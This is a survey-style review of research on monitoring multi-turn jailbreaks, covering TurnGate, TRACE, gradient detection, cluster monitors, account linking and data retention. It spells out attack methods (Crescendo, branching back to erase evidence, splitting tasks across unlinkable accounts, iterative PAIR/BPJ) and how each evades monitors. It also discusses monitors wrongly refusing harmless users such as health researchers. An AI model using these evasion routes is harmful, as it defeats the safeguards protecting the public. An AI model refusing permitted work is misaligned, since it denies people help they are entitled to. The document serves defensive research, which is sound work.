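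Hu and colleagues also tried an attacker that adapts to the filter. It wrote three versions of each Crescendo message, and its success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo with the filter at η = 0 rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But it always sent the version the filter scored as most dangerous. Someone trying to get past the filter would send the one scored least dangerous, so the test provides little evidence about evasion.

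### Checking each reply before the user sees it

A user's messages may not show how far an attack has progressed, because the same question can get a harmless general answer or a dangerous one that supplies a missing detail. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the transcript, the new message and the chat model's draft reply, then either delivers the draft or replaces it with a refusal.

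TurnGate is designed to find the first turn at which the replies so far, together with the draft reply, would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. Blocking later lets that information out, and blocking earlier may stop someone who is only curious. Training rewarded TurnGate for blocking at exactly that turn and penalised it for missing the turn, blocking too early or stopping a harmless conversation.

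The training conversations came from an automated attacker that searches a tree of conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, returning to an earlier point whenever a line of questioning fails. Shen and colleagues collected 8,000 successful attacks this way, along with 8,000 harmless conversations that use similar technical vocabulary. They set aside 15% of the original requests for testing.

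| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the replies too | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| TurnGate after the first stage of training | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Reading the replies wasn't enough by itself. With them, GPT-5.2 stopped half as many harmless conversations but missed nearly twice as many attacks. TurnGate's advantage seems to come mostly from its training, which is fairly specific to the subject it covers. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity.

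TurnGate stopped one harmless conversation in six. These conversations were deliberately hard to tell apart from attacks, so the rate would probably be lower in everyday use, but a chemistry student might still have harmless conversations stopped. TurnGate also blocked 40.9% of the attacks before they had become dangerous, which suggests that it often reacts to the general direction of a conversation.

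The figures in the table come from recorded conversations, in which the attacker could not respond to a block. Shen and colleagues also ran a live test in which the attacker could go back after a block or an unhelpful reply and try another route. Against a monitor that missed 17.7% of recorded attacks, the attacker succeeded on 26% of goals within five attempts and on just under 68% within 25. Two other monitors did worse.

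The live test had no group of attackers who could only restart the conversation, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from going back to earlier points and how much came from having more attempts.

Branching also creates a problem for TurnGate. Suppose a goal requires four pieces of information, and TurnGate blocks the reply that would supply the fourth. If the attacker returns to the end of the second turn and asks for the fourth piece there, the new transcript will contain only the first, second and fourth pieces, but the attacker will still have the third from the original branch.

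### Training the model on multi-turn attacks

Developers can also train the chat model itself to recognise a multi-turn attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a structured assessment before each reply. The model first lists any of 11 signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a gradual escalation. It then makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is an attacker, and rates each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines what it does:

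| Risk score | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A full answer |
| 3 | A limited answer without practical details |
| 4 or 5 | A refusal |

The separate ratings matter most in unclear cases. When the model rated the argument for an attack at 5 or 6, it shifted from refusing towards answering in full as its rating of the argument for a harmless explanation rose.

Miah and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 conversations from five published attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. They first trained it to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate assessments and replies that suited them. They tested it on 120 new behaviours and seven attacks, two of which were absent from the training data.

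| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average success of seven attacks | Success of Chain of Attack | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| With the filter by Hu and colleagues | 50.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 44.4% | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 45.8% | 78.8% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 21.7% | 93.3% |

X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard also had multi-turn safety training, but they learned to give safe replies without first writing an assessment. X-Guard's training conversations came from X-Teaming, which still succeeded against it on 58.3% of behaviours. Hu and colleagues' filter worked well against ActorAttack, which succeeded 7.5% of the time, but badly against several other attacks. However, Miah and colleagues ran the filter at η = 0, and the stricter setting would probably have stopped more attacks.

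TRACE did somewhat worse on the two unfamiliar attacks, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training worked about as well on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%. The training had little effect on scores in most general ability tests. The assessment uses an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks.

TRACE answered as many harmless requests as the original model, but these requests were single messages, so the result doesn't show how often TRACE would refuse someone late in a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject. TRACE rarely found signs of manipulation in ordinary multi-turn conversations, which is encouraging, but those conversations mostly avoided sensitive subjects.

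Of the seven attacks, only Chain of Attack could return to points before the latest turn. The others could only retry the latest turn or restart the conversation, so their results don't measure the effect of branching. Chain of Attack had the highest success rate against TRACE on both Llama and Qwen. Branching may have little to do with this, because Chain of Attack was also the most successful attack on the original Llama and had up to 30 rounds of search per behaviour.

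There is still reason to expect branching to weaken TRACE. During attacks, it chose a full answer 97% of the time on the first turn and a refusal 76% of the time by the seventh, as signs of manipulation accumulated in the transcript. It is also instructed to treat repeated rewording after refusals as strong evidence of an attack. An attacker who returns to a point before the refusals removes that evidence. TRACE's earlier assessments don't help, because the transcript it reads contains only the messages and final replies.

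### Gradient-based detection in real conversations

A September 2026 study tested GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages. GradSafe pairs a message with a short expression of agreement and calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that agreement more likely. Harmful messages tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a message by how closely its gradient matches the average for known harmful ones.

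Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, extended this to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. They report the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

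With groups of three messages, this probability was 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from another model. It fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the harmless artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Real users ask ambiguous questions, play roles and discuss sensitive subjects, while the artificial conversations were short, polished and about topics such as cooking and travel. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak attempts, which Sheta and colleagues left in because real traffic contains them.

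More context made the detector less accurate. The probability fell from 0.81 for single messages to 0.74 for the whole history at once. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one, the same problem that *Cognitive Firewall* raises about averages. Even with single messages, a threshold that flagged 10% of the real harmless conversations caught only about half the attacks.

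The detector did worst against Crescendo. For 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the probability was 0.50 with single messages. With groups of three it was 0.31, which means the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary conversations. The detector reads only the user's messages, and in Crescendo the harmful content usually appears first in the model's replies. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was only slightly better than chance even against the human-written attacks. The detector can therefore pick up some attacks on one model, but not reliably enough to be used to block conversations.

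All these scores come from recorded conversations. The Crescendo attacker could backtrack up to ten times while producing them, but it was responding to refusals from the chat model, not to the detector. No attacker tried to get past the detector by branching, so these results measure the detector only on linear interaction. Since the detector keeps the highest score in the transcript, a branching attacker could remove that score by going back to before the message that received it.

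### Judging the path or the reply

The running score depends on which turns remain in the transcript. A filter can instead check only whether the current reply contains harmful instructions. If an attacker goes back and obtains the same reply by another route, the filter gives the same result, because it doesn't use the earlier turns.

An attacker can still retry. Suppose the filter misses 3% of harmful replies, and the chat model produces a different harmful reply each time. If the misses are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one of 30 replies will get through. As with refusals by the model, retries would help more with some requests than with others.

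TRACE evaluates paths through a conversation, but Miah and colleagues also tested it against an attack that sends single messages, with no earlier conversation to remove. The attack succeeded against the trained model on 11.7% of behaviours within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, compared with 67.5% and 90.8% against the original Llama model. Training greatly reduced the attack's success, but further attempts still helped the attacker.

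Defenders can't avoid the problem of branching simply by using a filter that judges only the current reply, because it would miss a plan assembled from individually acceptable replies, as may have happened in the GAO tests. TurnGate is meant to cover both cases by judging the reply in light of the transcript, so its judgment depends partly on the path the conversation took.

*Cognitive Firewall* combines both kinds of check. It first checks the user's intent, the context for manipulation and the conversation for escalation. If the message passes, the chat model answers and a final check looks for harm in the reply. An attacker who returns to an earlier turn might get past the escalation check, but the reply would still have to pass the final check.

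*THRD* (2026) describes a defence with one component that judges the conversation history and another that judges the reply. The second runs only after the user has received the reply, and its verdict counts from the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete failure, but can show where a conversation is heading. In a linear conversation, the verdict can affect the next reply. But an attacker who can branch could read a reply, return to the turn before it and continue from there. The verdict would affect the new branch only if the provider had stored it outside the transcript.

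## Monitors that remember across conversations

An attacker who returns to an earlier turn can undo a risk score calculated from the transcript, but not a record the provider keeps elsewhere. With such a record, a monitor can compare a new request with abandoned branches, earlier chats and requests from other people's accounts. This works well against attackers who send many similar requests and haven't adapted to the monitor. It also blocks more users who mean no harm, and the provider has to store data that some customers don't want kept.

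### From images to text

Researchers first tried monitors with memory on image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. An attacker who sees only the labels can fool a classifier by changing a picture slightly, checking the label and trying again many times. Each altered picture looks ordinary on its own, but the pictures are near-copies of one another. The defences studied before 2019 judged each picture separately. That year, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that keeps a user's past pictures and raises an alarm if a new one is too similar to them.

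*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the detector starts checking only once it has stored k queries, and can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries. Someone also has to decide how similar queries must be to trigger an alarm. A looser definition catches more attacks, but also flags more users who happen to send similar pictures. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and examined how this trade-off affects an attacker's progress.

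Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* why text is harder to handle than images. Near-copies of a picture have similar pixels, but people can ask for the same thing in completely different words, so the detector has to compare meanings. Harmless users also often send similar requests, so a group of similar requests isn't suspicious in itself, and the detector has to judge what the group is asking for. The record also has to cover all users, because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts.

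### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Some attackers split a harmful task into parts that look harmless, get an answer to each and combine the answers, so they don't need to repeat a request. Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark measures how much this helps someone who already has a weak model that never refuses.

The test used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, selected from 4,800 machine-written ones. Strong models could answer the selected questions, safety-trained models refused them, and weak models usually got them wrong. In the attack, a weak model split each question into parts, a stronger model answered the parts, and the weak model used those answers to choose an option. The table shows how often the attacker got the right option.

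| Stronger model | Question asked directly | Crescendo | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts helped most against the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the parts. Some of the right answers were guesses, since the weak model alone did about as well as chance, but guessing can't explain the differences between the columns for GPT-5.

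A filter that reads one message at a time sees little evidence of harm when an attacker splits a question into parts. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 parts of questions that models refuse and parts of similar questions that models answer freely. It scored a randomly chosen harmful part higher than a harmless one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. For ordinary jailbreak prompts, the figure was 71%.

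They then tried having the monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, which a second model read together. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the probability rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. But the false-positive rate still rose sharply when harmful messages made up only a small part of a user's history. The method also assumes that the provider can tell which messages come from the same person.

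Real attackers split their work. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analyses prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It reports that dividing risky work between several sessions and files was an effective way past the models' safeguards. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes Hephaestus, an attack toolkit with more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

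The logs don't show how common this is, because Talos could study only attackers who had left traces. Many of those attackers got what they wanted just by claiming to have permission. The logs do show two limits of any monitor run by a single provider. When one model refused, an attacker switched to an uncensored one, where the first provider could no longer see the requests. In another case, the model objected only after it had supplied the basic attack software.

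### How the cluster monitor works

Brown and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts while an attack is still going on. It handles each request in five steps.

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its context and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
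3. The monitor compares this vector with the average vector of each existing cluster of requests. If the closest one is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
5. A second model steps in if the new request is fairly suspicious itself or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions. It reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

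The third step can be shown with vectors of only two numbers. If a cluster's average is (1, 0), a new request with the vector (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, the request joins the cluster, and the cluster's average moves to about (0.95, 0.32). A request with the vector (0, 1) then has a similarity of only 0.32, so it starts its own cluster. Real vectors have far more numbers, but the calculation works the same way.

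The monitor is fast enough for live use because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster averages instead of every earlier transcript. Most requests never reach the second model, and about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, knows the goal and gives small tasks to GPT-5.2 agents in separate contexts, as if they belonged to different accounts. That model solved none of the chosen cybersecurity tasks by itself, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

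They hid the attacks among harmless coding and web conversations, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |

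The cluster monitor did better in both settings, but both monitors did worse with more harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so an attacker who was caught may already have received useful answers. Even a low false-positive rate can mean many false alarms. In one example with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% would flag about 400 harmless conversations.

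Brown and colleagues then had six people who fully understood how the monitor worked attack it for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. At first, some attacks were not reviewed because their requests were spread across several neighbouring clusters, so the final version compares a request with a set of related clusters.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. People who were refused tended to try variants of the same attack under other user IDs, and the second model could read these variants together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within the same conversation helped at first, but made little difference beyond about 8,000 tokens.

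### Repeated attempts with one bit of feedback

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues, including researchers from the MATS research programme and the UK AI Security Institute, tested a version of this monitor against attacks that depend on repeated attempts. The attacker varies the text around a harmful request and learns only whether the defence allowed or blocked each attempt.

Their version uses two models. The first classifies each message separately. Once a cluster has five different messages, the second checks a sample of them to determine whether the cluster is an attack. If it is, the monitor blocks every later message that falls into the cluster. This is stricter than Brown and colleagues' monitor, which only determines whether to block the current request.

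Sabolić and colleagues used 35 HarmBench behaviours. Two of the attacks, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) and Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), use the result of each attempt to improve the next. A third makes many independent attempts.

| Attack | Requests allowed per behaviour | Success against the classifier alone | Success with the cluster monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
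| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Independent attempts | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

Against the classifier alone, the attacker succeeded on 21 of the 35 behaviours by persisting, without using any feedback. With the monitor, the attacker's similar messages fell into the same few clusters. Once the monitor had blocked these, the attacker received only refusals, which gave it nothing to learn from.

This protection raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.35% with the classifier alone to 3.5% with the full system. The harmless messages came from public collections of real chats, but Sabolić and colleagues had removed anything borderline, so the rate would probably be higher in real use. If the clustering threshold is too low, harmless messages join large clusters that the monitor then blocks, and if it is too high, an attack can spread over many small clusters and go undetected.

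The PAIR result also depends on tuning. With better settings, the attack succeeded on about 26% of behaviours, and on 49% with ten times as many requests. Better instructions for the first classifier reduced the tuned attack's success rate to 0% in a test on 15 behaviours. But attackers who adapted to the monitor succeeded on up to 100% of behaviours, and could also raise the share of harmless messages it blocked by 5.2 percentage points.

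Most of the behaviours were hard for BPJ, which favours the monitor because a longer search leaves more evidence. On ten easier behaviours, though, the monitor also stopped every unadapted BPJ attack. Only one of the 35 main behaviours concerned chemical or biological harm, so the results are weak evidence about those risks.

The study doesn't test branching, because every attempt was a single message. An attempt succeeded if the defence let it through, whether or not a chat model would have answered. The attacker therefore had no favourable replies to keep or refusals to remove from a transcript.

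### How a monitor might handle branches

None of these studies tested a cluster monitor on branches from a shared checkpoint, so what follows is inference. Branches from the same checkpoint all begin with exactly the same text, a clue that the attackers in the November study did not leave. A provider could fingerprint the transcript after each turn and count how many different messages users sent from that point and how many of those the model refused.

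A cluster monitor might find the branches without exact fingerprints, because their vectors would be similar. It would also keep the suspicious messages from branches the attacker abandoned. The red-team results are encouraging because activity in other sessions made detection more likely, and activity in abandoned branches could do the same.

But a long shared opening could also hide what matters. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that a transcript's vector is a weighted average, with 90% on the opening and 10% on the last message, and that unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.

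| Two transcripts being compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same opening, unrelated last messages | 0.99 |
| Unrelated openings, same last message | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor would put a harmless continuation in the same cluster as a harmful one, and would miss that two people had sent the same harmful message after different openings. If it then blocked the whole cluster, a user who had gone back to ask something harmless couldn't continue. Real embedding models don't simply average their input, but the example suggests that a monitor should compare last messages separately, as well as comparing full transcripts.

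Shared openings are also common among harmless users. Every conversation in an app may start with the same instructions and greeting, and a provider could leave these out of the comparison. Some people fork a coding session or reword a question, and looking at refusals as well as the number of branches could help separate them from attackers.

Both versions of the monitor ignore exact duplicates so that one repeated message can't fill a cluster. This makes sense against a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same message, but Nguyen and colleagues found that an unchanged retry can succeed against a chat model. A monitor for chat models would therefore need to count repeats, even if it stored the text only once.

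### Linking accounts

The earlier calculation showed that a limit on refusals loses most of its effect if an attacker can take a saved conversation to a new account. A monitor that covers all accounts could prevent this, but only if it can recognise which requests belong together.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) examines an attacker who splits a task into parts and requests each from an account that the provider can't link to the others. Ordinary users request the same parts for their own reasons. Even a monitor that interprets every request correctly can't identify which answers one person will combine.

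To stop a task, the monitor has to block at least one part that the attacker needs. If it can't tell the attacker's request for that part from the harmless ones, it has to treat them all alike. Let D be the number of harmless requests it would block by stopping every task in the cheapest way, and B the number it is willing to block. If the attacker has one try at each part, the lowest success rate that any monitor can guarantee across the tasks is

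1 − B/D

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks with 365 parts in total. If one harmless user requests each part, stopping all the tasks means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. A provider willing to block only 1% of harmless requests can block 3.65 on average, which leaves the attacker with a 96% success rate. If everyone who is blocked can try once more, the attacker's success rate rises to about 98%.

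They then tested real monitors, which were allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On new kinds of task, every monitor that stayed within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. A monitor modelled on Brown and colleagues' design blocked nothing.

This is consistent with the better results that Brown and colleagues reported, because they hid attacks among mostly unrelated conversations, while Sun and colleagues surrounded each part of an attack with harmless requests for the same thing. It is unknown how often real traffic contains such closely matching requests. Some parts of an attack may be routine programming questions, while others may be requests so unusual that hardly anyone else makes them.

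A monitor that knew who would combine the answers could stop every attack in the test without blocking any harmless requests. Better information about identity may therefore help more than better analysis of the requests themselves. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts reliably, requiring payment, limiting request rates, and adding other obstacles to creating new identities.

An attacker who continues a saved conversation on a new account may be easier to link than the attackers in this test, because the transcript has the same opening. By the same inference as before, a provider could match the fingerprints even if nothing else connected the accounts. An attacker who retyped the messages in a new chat would get different replies, so the provider would have to rely on similar wording.

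Many people use Anthropic's models through another company's app, and all their requests may arrive under that company's account. On October 20, 2026, Anthropic launched user profiles, which make it easier to link a customer's requests by letting the company indicate which customer each one is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole company, and since October 21 the company can check whether Anthropic has done so.

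Profiles could help a monitor separate one person's repeated attempts from the traffic of thousands of others. They would also reduce the harm to other users when Anthropic enforces its rules. But the provider depends on the app to identify its users correctly, and an attacker who can easily open new accounts in the app will also get new profiles.

### Keeping the data

A monitor can compare a request only with what the provider has kept. Anthropic therefore requires customers to let it keep prompts and replies from its strongest models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". The rule first covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and now includes the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. It also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

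Automated systems review the stored data by default. Anthropic deletes the data after the 30 days unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the data. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether the automated systems form clusters like those in the research.

This can be a serious obstacle for customers who have agreements against data storage. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that they can limit the effect by turning on retention for only one workspace, a separate area of their account. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. It planned to roll this out in phases from autumn 2026 and is letting eligible customers use the Fable models without retention in the meantime.

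CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates this change, because 30-day retention remains the default. Customers with an exemption are still subject to filters that check requests as they arrive, but those filters can't detect that a request repeats an earlier one that nobody kept.

Storing the data with each customer may protect privacy while still allowing monitoring within that customer's account. Finding an attacker who used accounts at several companies would be harder, because the monitor would have to combine some information from all of them, though not necessarily full conversations. Fingerprints would be enough to find exact copies of a transcript, but the second model in a cluster monitor has to read the suspicious messages themselves, including some from people who did nothing wrong.

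### Who gets blocked by mistake

A false-positive rate of 3.5% is high for a product that people use all day. If mistakes were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless messages would have a 51% chance of having at least one blocked. At the classifier's own rate of 0.35%, the chance would be 7%.

In practice, the monitor's mistakes wouldn't be independent. Blocking a cluster blocks everyone whose messages fall into it, so most users might notice nothing while people who work on a sensitive subject would be refused repeatedly. The public health researchers whom Claude blocked during a hantavirus outbreak are the kind of users most at risk. Rephrasing may not help them, because the monitor compares meanings and the new version could fall into the same cluster.

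A provider could respond to a suspicious cluster with a closer check instead of an automatic block. Brown and colleagues' monitor works more like this, since its second model makes a new decision about each request it reviews. That gives harmless users another chance, but it gives attackers one too. A provider could also verify certain users in advance, as Anthropic does for organisations that want access to Mythos 5.2, and let them ask questions it would block from an unknown account.
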